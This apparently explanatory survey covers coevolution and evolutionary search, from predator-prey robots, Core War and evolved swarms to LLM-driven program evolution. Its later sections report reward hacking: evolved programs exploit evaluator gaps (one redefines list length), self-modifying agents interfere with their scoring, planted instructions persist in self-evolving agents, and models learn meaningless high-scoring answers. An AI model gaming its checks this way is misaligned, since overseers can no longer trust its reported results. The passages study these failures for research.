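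### Making winners less dominant

One remedy for disengagement is to stop rewarding agents for winning everything. Reduced virulence, which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe, gives an agent that wins a share x of its contests the fitness

f = 2x/v − x²/v²

The designer sets v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, winning every contest is best. When v is 0.5, an agent that wins half its contests gets the maximum score of 1, and an agent that wins them all gets 0. Selection then favours beatable opponents, much as a useful exam is one that only some students pass.

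The designer has to know which population has the advantage and how large that advantage is. A later version adjusts v automatically from the population's average score. Neither version can rank agents that all win every contest, because they all have the same x. The correction therefore has to start before one population wins every contest.

### Testing against past opponents

Reduced virulence does not stop old strategies from coming back. To prevent this cycling, Rosin and Belew proposed a Hall of Fame, an archive that keeps the best agent of every generation as a future opponent. A predator that beats the current prey by ambush but loses to the prey of 30 generations ago then scores lower than it would against the current prey alone.

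Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations. The average Master Tournament scores now rose throughout the run and ended near the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but kept them longer, which gave selection time to refine them.

When Nolfi and Floreano matched the best robots from both experiments directly against each other, the Hall of Fame robots tended to be better, but by less than the tournament scores suggested. The tournament probably overstates their ability, since it uses the same kind of opponents that they evolved against.

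The archive also weakens the pressure from current rivals. By generation 100, on average only one of a robot's ten opponents comes from the latest ten generations. If every agent faced the whole archive instead, the number of contests would grow without limit. Some archives therefore keep only distinct agents that no other agent dominates. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses a size-limited archive and a rule for returning to earlier agents, and reports more stable learning in games with cycles.

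An archive can produce a good all-round strategy only if one exists and mutation can reach it. Funes and Pujals considered an algorithm that accepts a mutant only if it beats every one of the last N champions. If the game's cycles cancel out exactly, the algorithm still wanders at random, whatever the value of N.

A different approach treats the result against each opponent as a separate objective and selects the agents on the Pareto front. Noble and Watson found that this produced better poker strategies than ordinary coevolution. Pareto selection discards less information than a total score, but it still depends on which opponents are in the population.

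### AlphaStar's exploiters

An archive of past opponents exposes only weaknesses that one of them has already exploited. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, added agents trained to find new ones. AlphaStar started from records of human games and then learned mainly by reinforcement learning, but its training had the same problem with cycles.

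DeepMind organised the agents into a league that also kept frozen copies of earlier agents. The main agents trained against the whole league. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. An exploiter did not have to play well in general, because even a surprise attack that beat only the main agent made that agent learn to defend against it.

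This method relies on the exploiters finding the weaknesses that matter before a real opponent does. It also takes a lot of computing to train the exploiters, which nobody intends to deploy.

Later researchers applied self-play, in which agents train against themselves or related agents, well beyond such games. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) cites work on self-driving cars and a 2025 method by Dharna, Lu and Clune in which language models write the competing agents. One of the games used to test that method was again a contest between a pursuer and an evader.

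### Better sensors and richer surroundings

Nolfi and Floreano also reduced cycling without an archive. They suspected that the prey kept switching strategies because its poor sensors limited how much it could improve any one strategy. They gave it a camera with a 240-degree view and returned to using opponents from the previous ten generations. Both sides' Master Tournament scores rose significantly, although the prey usually won.

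Adding the Hall of Fame to this version raised the tournament scores further, but the robots that had evolved without it tended to win in direct contests. The results varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence that the Hall of Fame did harm, though better evidence that a higher tournament score does not guarantee a better robot.

In another version, the prey had no camera, and each robot competed in five arenas, some with obstacles. Nolfi and Floreano reasoned that avoiding obstacles is useful against any opponent, so selection would eliminate robots that lost this skill in a sudden change of strategy. Some runs improved significantly, but the average rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations.

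In Nolfi and Floreano's last experiment, coevolution usually produced better predators than evolution against a fixed opponent. The robots had lamps and light sensors instead of cameras, in an arena with 13 obstacles. The prey typically waited until the predator was about 10 cm away and then fled. Nolfi and Floreano took the best prey from each of ten runs and evolved new predators against that prey alone. In eight of the ten cases, the best new predators caught it less than 15 per cent of the time. By contrast, the best coevolved predators caught the best coevolved prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of the ten runs.

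The new predators had a bootstrap problem, because almost all of the first generation scored zero. The coevolved predators had started against clumsy prey, which improved along with them.

But the reverse test succeeded, as new prey could evolve to escape each of the best coevolved predators. In the earlier experiments, new robots on either side could also learn to beat a fixed champion. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that in some tasks any single opponent, however sophisticated, can be defeated by a simple, specialised strategy. If no strategy beats every opponent, the best a population can do is switch to suit the current one, so cycling is not really a failure of the search.

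### Sorting networks and the tests that evolved against them

Some tasks do have a solution that beats every opponent. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which sort numbers through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim was to sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. A network that correctly sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers, so 65,536 (2¹⁶) tests are enough to check it completely.

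Hillis first scored each network on a random sample of test lists. The 65,536 networks were arranged on a grid, and each mated with its neighbours. Every network started with 32 steps that most of the best known designs shared. A few good solutions soon spread over separate areas of the grid, and then progress usually stopped. After the first few generations, almost every network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished between them.

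Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for each list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort.

| Method | Steps in the best network for 16 numbers |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, by hand, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and Floyd and Knuth, by hand, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, by hand, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, by hand, 1969 | 60 |
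| Evolution with random tests | 65 |
| Evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

The evolving tests made it hard for the networks to stay at a local optimum. Once many networks shared a flaw, any test that exposed it scored well and spread, lowering those networks' scores until better ones replaced them. Hillis reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands.

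The table gives only the best step count from each method, so it does not show how much the runs varied, but Hillis says the runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster. The constant change that made the predators and prey forget good strategies was useful here. A network that sorts every list passes any new test, so the search had a definite end point.

### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

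Core War, a programming game from 1984, lies between these two cases. Small programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, which holds their instructions and data. A warrior can destroy another by overwriting its code with an instruction that ends any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for the enemy before they attack.

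Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. At each time step of a battle, the surviving warriors split that step's points equally. A battle between two warriors is worth 2 points in total, so if one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

They first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time, taken from a set of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the set, but on average each one did so against only 27.9 per cent.

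Kumar and colleagues' main method, Digital Red Queen, evolves a new warrior each round to beat the champions of earlier rounds, then adds the winner to those champions. Within a round, MAP-Elites preserves different kinds of warrior. When they stopped preserving this variety, the search did significantly worse. They ran the method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written ones.

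The champions became more general over the rounds, beating or tying with a larger average share of human-written warriors even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. That version also produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles among its champions. The number of cycles fell by 77 per cent when new warriors faced up to ten past champions. Kumar and colleagues picked out one strong warrior that defeated 80 per cent of the human-written warriors.

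The human-written warriors are a better test than a Master Tournament because they come from outside the run. The results against them show that the champions' gains were not limited to matches against their own ancestors.

Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. This suggests that some general way of fighting works well in Core War. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. Within a run, some slowing down was inevitable because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing set of opponents.

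A general warrior can still have a weakness that a specialist could exploit. The specialists evolved against fixed opponents had collectively defeated 89.1 per cent of the human-written warriors outright.

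## Simulated prey that evolve to swarm: when the rules cannot be written first

The first well-known computer flock did not evolve. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock without drawing a separate path for every bird, and wrote three rules for each bird to follow:

1. Avoid hitting nearby birds.
2. Match their speed and heading.
3. Stay close to them.

Earlier rules take precedence over later ones. The second rule also supports the first, because birds that fly at the same speed in the same direction are unlikely to collide soon. No rule describes the flock as a whole, yet a convincing flock appears when many birds follow these rules together.

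Reynolds admitted that success was hard to measure objectively and relied partly on viewers recognising a flock at once. That is good enough for animation, but the model can't explain why animals flock, since its third rule already makes each bird stay close to the others. In *An Evolved, Vision-Based Behavioral Model of Coordinated Group Motion*, Reynolds (1992) later bred control programs for hunted herds of about 20 animals instead, scoring them by the herd's average lifespan.

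Ivanov and Palamas argue for this second approach in complex ecologies, where the rules are hard to define beforehand. They warn against premature convergence, instability and fitness functions that bias evolution in a particular direction.

No fitness function can literally meet that last demand, because every fitness function favours some behaviours over others. A more useful test is whether it rewards flocking itself. Rewarding birds for staying near each other would restate Reynolds's third rule, but rewarding prey for staying alive leaves open whether they should group, scatter or hide.

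### Swarming to confuse a predator

Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) used a survival score in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* to test the idea that a predator attacking a moving group has trouble singling out a target.

Each trial put one predator and 50 prey in a closed square arena for 2,000 time steps. All 50 prey were copies of one genome. The predator moved three times as fast as the prey but turned more slowly. If A(t) is the number of prey alive at step t, the scores were

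prey: A(1) + A(2) + … + A(2000)

predator: [50 − A(1)] + [50 − A(2)] + … + [50 − A(2000)]

A catch at step 500 lowers the prey's score by about 1,500 points and raises the predator's by the same amount. The two scores always add up to 100,000, and neither depends directly on where the prey are.

In half the experiments, the predator was confusable. Its chance of a successful attack was

P = 1/N

where N is the number of prey that it could see within 30 units of its target, including the target itself. It always caught a lone prey, but one of five in view only 20 per cent of the time. Since it could attack only once every ten steps, catching one of those five took about 50 steps on average.

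Olson and colleagues ran each version 180 times for 1,200 generations.

| | Confusable predator | Predator without confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the prey formed swarms | 70% | 0% |
| Average number of prey within 30 units of each other | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| Average distance to the nearest prey | 22.5 | 46.7 |
| Average number of survivors out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

A predator that can be confused is at no disadvantage against isolated prey, so the extra prey must have survived because they grouped together. The predator attacked swarming prey more often, but more of its attacks failed.

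The evolved prey had sensors for detecting the predator but ignored them and steered only by the other prey. Someone writing the rules by hand would probably have started with "flee from the predator". The predators evolved to turn in one direction until a prey appeared near the centre of their view and then chase it, which led them to attack the edges of the swarm.

### The same score with a different attack

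These prey were clones and shared one score, so they had no reason to compete with each other. Hamilton had proposed that animals group for a more selfish reason, with each trying to keep others between itself and the predator. Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) tested this "selfish herd" idea in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*. They gave each of 250 prey its own genome and scored it by the number of steps it survived.

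In their first experiments, the computer removed prey at regular intervals after an initial period with no removals. They varied how it chose which prey to remove and ran each version 100 times, for up to 40,000 generations.

| Attacks | What evolved |
|---|---|
| None | Prey spread out |
| On the prey nearest a random point | Swarms, after 5,000 generations or more |
| On the prey nearest a point that wandered through the arena | Swarms, within 1,000 generations |
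| On the outside of the group | Swarms, within 1,000 generations |
| On the outside, with occasional attacks on the densest area | Weaker swarming |
| On the outside, with frequent attacks on the densest area | No swarming |

An attack on the densest area removed the target and every other prey within 30 units. In the "frequent" version, these attacks came every 25 steps and the outside attacks came every 10.

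The score was the same in every row, so it can't account for the differences. Moving inwards helps prey when attacks come from outside but harms them when attacks target the densest area.

Olson and colleagues then let predators evolve as well. Under a rule that made crowded targets harder to catch, the prey swarmed within 400 generations. Without that rule, they still scattered after 10,000 generations. Even with the rule, the prey swarmed only when the predators were faster than they were.

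### Swarms without confusion

Demšar and Lebar Bajec (2017), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviour in an Artificial World*, evolved prey with human-readable rules. For example, a rule might turn a prey right if the nearest predator is on its left. The rules are fuzzy, so "left" can be partly true. Several rules can therefore apply at once, and the prey turns by a blend of their results. The first prey had random rules.

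Each prey started with 1,000 units of energy and gained one per time step. It lost 10 for a collision or for straying outside a square living area, and it died if its energy ran out or a predator caught it. Two living prey, picked in proportion to their energy, then became the parents of its replacement.

Demšar and Lebar Bajec did not model predator confusion because, combined with attacks on the nearest or most isolated prey, it might steer evolution towards grouping. Each predator used one of four tactics at random. Attacks on the nearest or the most isolated prey should favour grouping, while attacks on the most central prey or on dense areas should favour scattering.

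Prey grouped in all 20 runs, and their average local density was about three times that of randomly placed prey. In 11 runs they mostly circled a common centre, and in five they mostly travelled in the same direction. One run produced a disordered swarm, and in the other three the groups kept changing form.

The penalty for leaving the living area might alone have pushed the prey together. To check this, Demšar and Lebar Bajec repeated the 20 runs without predators and found practically no grouping. Local density fell in all but two of these runs, as the prey spread out and learned to avoid one another. This is a good control because it removed only the predators and kept the penalties.

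Whether prey evolved to match a neighbour's heading, one of Reynolds's three rules, also depended on the predators. In *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement*, Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec (2016) divided eight predators between two tactics at a time. When both tactics favoured grouping, the prey usually formed dense, circling groups. Parallel movement was most likely when one tactic favoured grouping, the other favoured scattering, and neither dominated.

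### What a survival score leaves to the designer

A fitness function that rewards only survival can still bias behaviour, because the designer decides what the prey have to survive. When Olson and colleagues narrowed their confusable predator's view from 180 degrees to 60, swarming disappeared because few other prey were in view during an attack. At 120 degrees, the prey swarmed about half as densely as at 180.

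The confusion rule is an assumption about animals. A review cited by Olson and colleagues found that predators seemed confused in 16 of 25 predator–prey systems. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points*, a study of hawks hunting bats, describes the evidence for the effect as "far from universal". Some predators even depend on prey forming groups. In *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey*, Cooper and Herbert-Read (2026) give the example of blue whales, which would lose energy feeding on krill that were too thinly spread.

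The shape of the arena matters as well. In the experiments by Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec, some of the prey evolved to scatter and then followed the border of their living area. This counted as circling in a group under the statistics used, although the prey were far apart and the border was meant only to confine them.

The designers had therefore put some of the bias into the surroundings, as Floreano and Mondada did when they gave their homing robot a battery and a charger. The swarming experiments still aren't circular, because the prey earned no points for grouping and scattered in many conditions. But they can show only that a certain predator is enough to make prey swarm in a certain world. Other evidence is needed to establish whether real predators and prey resemble the simulated ones.

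### A stable school that is not the safest

Individual prey that evolve to coordinate may not do so in the way that saves the most lives. Klamser and Romanczuk (2021) examined this in *Collective predator evasion*, using a model closer to Reynolds's. Their prey kept a preferred distance from their neighbours, aligned with them and fled from a nearby predator. In the main experiments, only the strength of each prey's alignment evolved.

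Random turns keep the school from moving in one direction unless alignment is strong. With the amount of randomness Klamser and Romanczuk used, the change came at an alignment strength of about 0.9, and the predator caught the fewest prey near this transition.

The low number of catches near 0.9 came from the school's shape. The prey were more spread out there, and larger distances between them went with fewer catches. Klamser and Romanczuk also tested whether prey near the transition respond especially well to each other, so that a warning travels quickly through the school. They repeated each attack on an identical school whose members did not flee. The number of prey saved by fleeing had no peak at the transition and kept rising as alignment grew stronger, so faster warnings do not explain the low number of catches near 0.9.

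Klamser and Romanczuk then let alignment evolve, scoring each prey by how rarely the predator caught it in 76 simulated attacks. Populations that started with an average alignment of 0, 5 or 10 all settled at around 4.4, nearly five times the value at the transition. They treat this as the evolutionarily stable value because selection moved both lower and higher averages towards it.

Selection moved the population away from the transition especially fast. Near that point, small differences in alignment affect where an individual ends up in the school. Prey that align more strongly gather in denser parts, where the predator is less likely to pick any one of them. They also seem better at actively avoiding the predator. Their offspring inherit the stronger alignment, and the school moves away from the arrangement in which it loses the fewest members.

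Position in the school matters less when alignment is strong, so something else must stop alignment from rising indefinitely. A prey that can't detect the predator escapes early by copying the turn of a neighbour that can. But aligning slows the escape of a prey right next to the predator, because many of its neighbours haven't detected the danger. Alignment should rise until this disadvantage cancels the benefit.

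Two results support this explanation. Except when the prey's urge to flee was weak, the stable alignment rose linearly with that urge, as a simplified calculation had predicted. Prey that did not flee settled just above the transition, close to the best value for the group.

The stable prey also aligned with each other too strongly to escape as well as they could, since the share saved by fleeing was highest at a lower alignment. Klamser and Romanczuk suggest that a prey gains more by not being targeted than by being good at escaping once it is targeted. But if it avoids being targeted, the predator may attack another prey instead, so the school need not benefit.

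As in the Hawk–Dove game, the group would do better with a different behaviour, but selection would undo it. Klamser and Romanczuk doubt that adding selection between schools would solve this, because earlier theoretical work found that even weak competition within groups can keep them from their optimum. A designer could remove that competition by building each school from clones, as Olson and colleagues did in their confusion experiment, but Klamser and Romanczuk did not test this.

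### Does reinforcement learning explore better?

Ivanov and Palamas suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative to evolution. Any method that learns by trial has to divide its effort between exploiting what already works and exploring something different. They argue that evolutionary algorithms favour exploitation and tend to get stuck, and that reinforcement learning balances the two better.

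The prey trained in a walled arena with food and a predator that did not learn. The predator chased the prey that had most recently entered its field of view, so prey could escape by running towards others. The prey received 0.5 points for eating, −1 for being caught and −0.5 for hitting a wall.

The wall penalty was essential because without it, the prey settled in a corner until the end of the episode and learned little. A prey that stays in a corner and is never caught gets 0 points, so one that looks for food needs more than two meals per capture to do better. At 0.1 points per meal, it would need more than ten, which would strengthen the incentive to stay in the corner, although Ivanov and Palamas regard the size of the food reward as essentially irrelevant if it is above zero.

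The corner looks very much like the local optimum they expect from evolution. Exploration during reinforcement learning didn't get the prey out of it, and their behaviour changed only after the designers changed the reward.

With the penalty in place, they compared two kinds of prey. Both could sense nearby objects, but one kind also knew the predator's position at all times. According to the paper's results section, the prey with only local senses grouped almost perfectly and the better-informed prey generally did not, but its conclusions state the reverse. The two sections also disagree about which kind the predator caught less often. The safest reading is that reinforcement learning produced grouping in one of the two versions.

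Neither reading supports the claim about exploration, because Ivanov and Palamas compared the trained prey with Reynolds's hand-written rules, not with an evolved population. A fair test would give evolved and trained prey the same senses, rewards and simulated time, and would repeat both methods many times.

An earlier experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can also get stuck. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019) gave a prey 1 point for each step it survived and −1,000 if the predator caught it. They trained one prey at a time and copied what it had learned to the others after each episode. The predator chose at random among nearby prey, so other prey nearby could distract it.

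The prey learned to flock, even though they would have lived longer if all of them had turned away from the predator and ignored each other. Hahn and colleagues suggest that flocking was a Nash equilibrium, because a prey that leaves while the others stay together is more likely to become the target. This explanation fits the training method, which changed one prey's behaviour while the others kept theirs, but they left a proper test of it to later work. It would also help to know how long a single prey survives if it turns away while the rest flock.

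Evolution has a mixed record on similar tasks, since 30 per cent of the runs with a confusable predator produced no swarms. Many researchers now combine evolution with reinforcement learning. The review *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes systems that use evolution to add variety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution is the method that explores too little.

Reinforcement learning also needs a designer to specify what counts as success, and some rewards specify more of the desired behaviour than others. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025) penalised agents for being too far apart or too crowded. These penalties closely resemble two of Reynolds's rules. The agents had to learn how strongly to align with their neighbours and move towards them. Li, Li and Zhao (2023) gave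 much less guidance in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*. Prey lost a point when caught, predators gained one for a catch, and both learned. The prey still developed flocking and swirling.

Designers can also add pressure outside the reward. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), a trial with four robots ends as soon as one hits something. This rule is meant to favour collision-free behaviour from the first generation.

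The choice of reward can matter more for some learning methods than for others. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) compared two methods for robots to learn to avoid wasting time on collisions. The robots first received a difference reward, like the one Agogino and Tumer used for rovers, and then a purely self-interested one. One method did much worse after the switch while the other did about as well as before, and the researchers could not yet explain why.

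## Programs and agents evolved by language models

Most of the earlier cases used random mutation. A language model can read a program before changing it, so its edits are more likely to run and to do something useful. Designers can therefore evolve programs hundreds of lines long, which random edits would nearly always break.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, starts from a simple program and builds a database of altered versions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The fitness function is the evaluator, which is code, normally written by the user, that runs each program and returns a score. A language model provides variation by proposing changes to some of the better programs. Selection makes high-scoring programs the parents of later ones. The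 database can use islands or MAP-Elites to keep different kinds of program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

Georgiev and colleagues usually used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that write one down directly. For example, the goal might be a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

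A program's score therefore depends on what earlier programs have left to improve. Programs that make large, rough improvements do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments may have the advantage later. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several.

Researchers can guide AlphaEvolve with hints as well as with the score. In one problem, the goal was to find the smallest set of points with a certain property in a plane of q² points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out a number of points that grew like q log q. The researchers then repeated the experiment but mentioned that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, and AlphaEvolve eventually found sets that did. If q is 961, that is the difference between roughly 6,600 and 29,800 points, ignoring constant factors. The hint worked by changing which programs the language model proposed,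 so it would not have helped a search that relied on random mutation.

### A list that changed the meaning of length

Georgiev and colleagues also saw programs exploit gaps in the evaluator. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can check only a limited number of points. A program can then score well with a function that dips below zero between those points.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Reward hacks, which raise the score without doing the task, were a frequent problem. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator, but the evaluator still had to handle whatever the programs returned. One program created a new type of list that, in a user's words, "updated the meaning of length". If an evaluator used the length of a list to count the spheres in a packing, such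 a list could hold ten spheres but give its length as 600.

GenProg's empty list also passed a poorly designed check, but random edits can easily delete code. They would hardly ever produce the several coordinated lines needed to define a new type of list. The study likewise attributes the ingenuity of these hacks to the language model.

A full run could take days and thousands of requests to the language model, so users first tested their set-up briefly. A second language model checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught some before the run began, but others appeared during the search. Users typically launched a short run, looked at pictures of the results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

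The study did not count the hacks or compare runs with and without the check. It was written by people who helped to build the interface, and they describe the evidence for their aids as limited. The evidence that hacks were common comes from interviews and message logs, but the users had little reason to exaggerate a problem that took up their time.

A strict evaluator can also leave the search without guidance. One user wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, and the score rose only when a program did so with one fewer plane. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for cutting nearly all the edges. The user worried that nearly complete solutions might look nothing like complete ones, so the new score would mislead the search. They discussed giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. In a problem about cylinders that all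 touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which worked better than they expected counting contacts to work.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies the same loop to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but it tests changes instead of proving their benefit. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, lets that agent modify its own code, and scores the modified agent on programming tasks. The agents cannot alter the archive's rules or how the system picks parents.

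Its developers reported that some agents nevertheless gamed their scores by interfering with the measurement instead of fixing the fault it was supposed to detect.

Other systems have changed what selection acts on or what agents may edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agents descended from it, because an agent that scores well today may still produce poor descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can also edit the procedure for making changes.

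*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that flaws are more serious in self-evolving agents than in ordinary ones. Restarting an ordinary agent clears a malicious instruction that it picked up during a conversation, but a self-evolving agent may have written the instruction into its memory, tools or weights, where later versions inherit it. If the flaw also raises the agent's score, selection spreads it. If an agent can rewrite its own safety checks, evolution can also remove them when doing so raises the score.

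The survey measured only part of this. Its case study of two open-source frameworks included 40 attacks on Hermes, a framework designed around self-evolution. All 40 persisted, and Hermes's security scanner blocked only one. This is good evidence that planted material can survive in one framework's saved state, but it doesn't show that a hack which arises by itself will pass down many generations of agents. The survey also rates 17 of 25 combinations of component and stage as having no effective defence, but this is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement.

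A flaw need not reach every descendant in order to spread. Let w be the number of offspring that agents with the flaw have, relative to the average, and u the chance that an edit happens to remove it. While the flaw is rare, its share of the population changes each generation by a factor of

w(1 − u)

If the flaw gives an agent 20 per cent more offspring and one edit in ten removes it, the flaw's share of the population is multiplied by 1.08 each generation, so it spreads. If the flaw does not affect the score, the factor is 0.9, and about 35 per cent of the original share is left after ten generations. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws that raise the score. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's makes recovery easier because designers who notice the flaw can return to an ancestor from before it appeared.

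### Sixty-nine versions of one exploit

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, observed an exploit spreading in this way among evolved programs. They analysed 600 runs of three AlphaEvolve-style methods on five tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly, but the evaluator accepted programs that scheduled only three.

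This kind of exploit produced the winning program in 3 of the 120 runs on that task. In the worst of those runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it gives. The 69 programs had different code, so counting distinct programs would have made the candidates look varied.

The language model itself may also limit variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but different, which is plausible, though they did not measure how varied the programs were. Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments give firmer evidence that variety matters in such searches, because their search did significantly worse without MAP-Elites.

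### What breeding adds to repeated sampling

To see how much evolution contributed, Oved and colleagues also had the language model, GPT-5 mini, write 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, without building on earlier programs. They used the fitness function only at the end, to choose the best program for each task.

An evolved program takes many more tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) to produce than a fresh one, because its prompt contains its parent and part of the archive. The second column below shows the ratio of tokens used for an evolved program to tokens used for a fresh one. The last column shows how far the three methods finished ahead of independent sampling with the same number of tokens, after Oved and colleagues had removed the exploits.

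| Task | Relative cost of an evolved program | Evolution's lead at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | 6.0 | 23 to 28% |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 1 to 4% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 5.8 | −1 to 5% |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | about 0% |

Evolution was at most 5 per cent better in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Oved and colleagues emphasise that earlier comparisons matched methods by number of programs instead of tokens, which gave evolution about six times the token budget. But in their own results, matching by tokens only reduced evolution's average lead from 9 per cent to 7 per cent.

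Removing the exploit had a much larger effect. One method had appeared to schedule transactions five times as well as sampling, but its lead fell to 2 per cent after the correction.

The comparison also favours sampling, because the runs ended when the sampled programs had almost stopped improving on most tasks but the evolved ones were still getting better. Longer runs would probably have widened the gap. The result also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on the three scheduling and planning tasks was 30 per cent, and its lead on data broadcasts was more than 50 per cent.

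Selection can still be useful, but these results show that its role changes when a language model writes the programs. No realistic number of random genomes would have included a good driver for the corridor robot, so selection had to accumulate many small gains. But a language model's first attempt may already be close to the best known program, in which case choosing the best of many attempts is nearly enough.

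Breeding is more useful when a solution needs several improvements that rarely occur together. Suppose a program needs three independent ideas, each of which appears in one attempt out of 100. A program written from scratch will have all three about once in a million attempts. If each idea raises the score by itself, a search that finds and keeps them one at a time needs about 300 attempts. The triangle problem may be of this kind, since Oved and colleagues found that editing a good solution kept producing improvements for a long time.

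Sampling does not prevent exploits, because the highest-scoring of 8,000 programs may use one. But the next-best sampled program was generated independently, whereas the next-best evolved program may be related to the best one and use the same exploit. Oved and colleagues had to discard three entire evolutionary runs because all the top programs in the archive used the exploit.

A program's results can also influence the next program without selection. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved short programs to land a simulated spacecraft. One method told the language model how each program had failed and gave it hints about the task. With about 45 requests to the model, this method's programs averaged 67 points, while two methods that gave less information averaged 9 and 6. The difference came from the information the model had when writing new programs, although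 the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the failure reports from that of the hints.

### Evolving the model's weights

The systems described so far leave the language model unchanged and evolve the code it writes. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) evolved the weights of language models directly and found less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

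Their method, an evolution strategy, makes 30 copies of a model in each generation and adds random noise to every weight. It scores the copies and combines them into a single new parent:

θ′ = θ + (α/30) [Z(1)ε(1) + Z(2)ε(2) + … + Z(30)ε(30)]

Here θ is the parent's list of weights, and copy n has the weights θ + σε(n), where ε(n) is random noise and σ sets its size. Z(n) is how many standard deviations copy n scored above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. The new parent moves towards copies that did well and away from those that did badly.

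Qiu and colleagues tested for reward hacking by training a model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red". "Blue" is also correct but scores −1, while three meaningless symbols score the maximum of 0.

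For comparison, Qiu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO sometimes trained the model to produce such symbols, but a large enough penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, yet they saw no hacking in any of its runs. At nearly equal rewards, the evolved model had also drifted only about half as far from the original as the GRPO-trained model.

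They offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO explores by choosing each token partly at random, so a long answer offers many chances to hit on a symbol that scores well, whereas the evolution strategy adds noise to the weights once and each copy then answers without further randomness. The second is that the evolution strategy raises the average score of many models with similar weights, which disfavours a hack that works only with very particular weights.

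Suppose a hack scores 0 in 60 per cent of the noisy copies but fails in the rest, which score −50. Its average is −20. A model that gives honest answers and scores −3 in every copy has a better average, although its best score is lower. If the hack worked in 95 per cent of copies, its average would be −2.5, which is better than the honest model's. By this reasoning, the method only guards against hacks that noise often breaks. Sims's falling towers were more robust than that, since a slightly shorter tower still falls a long way.

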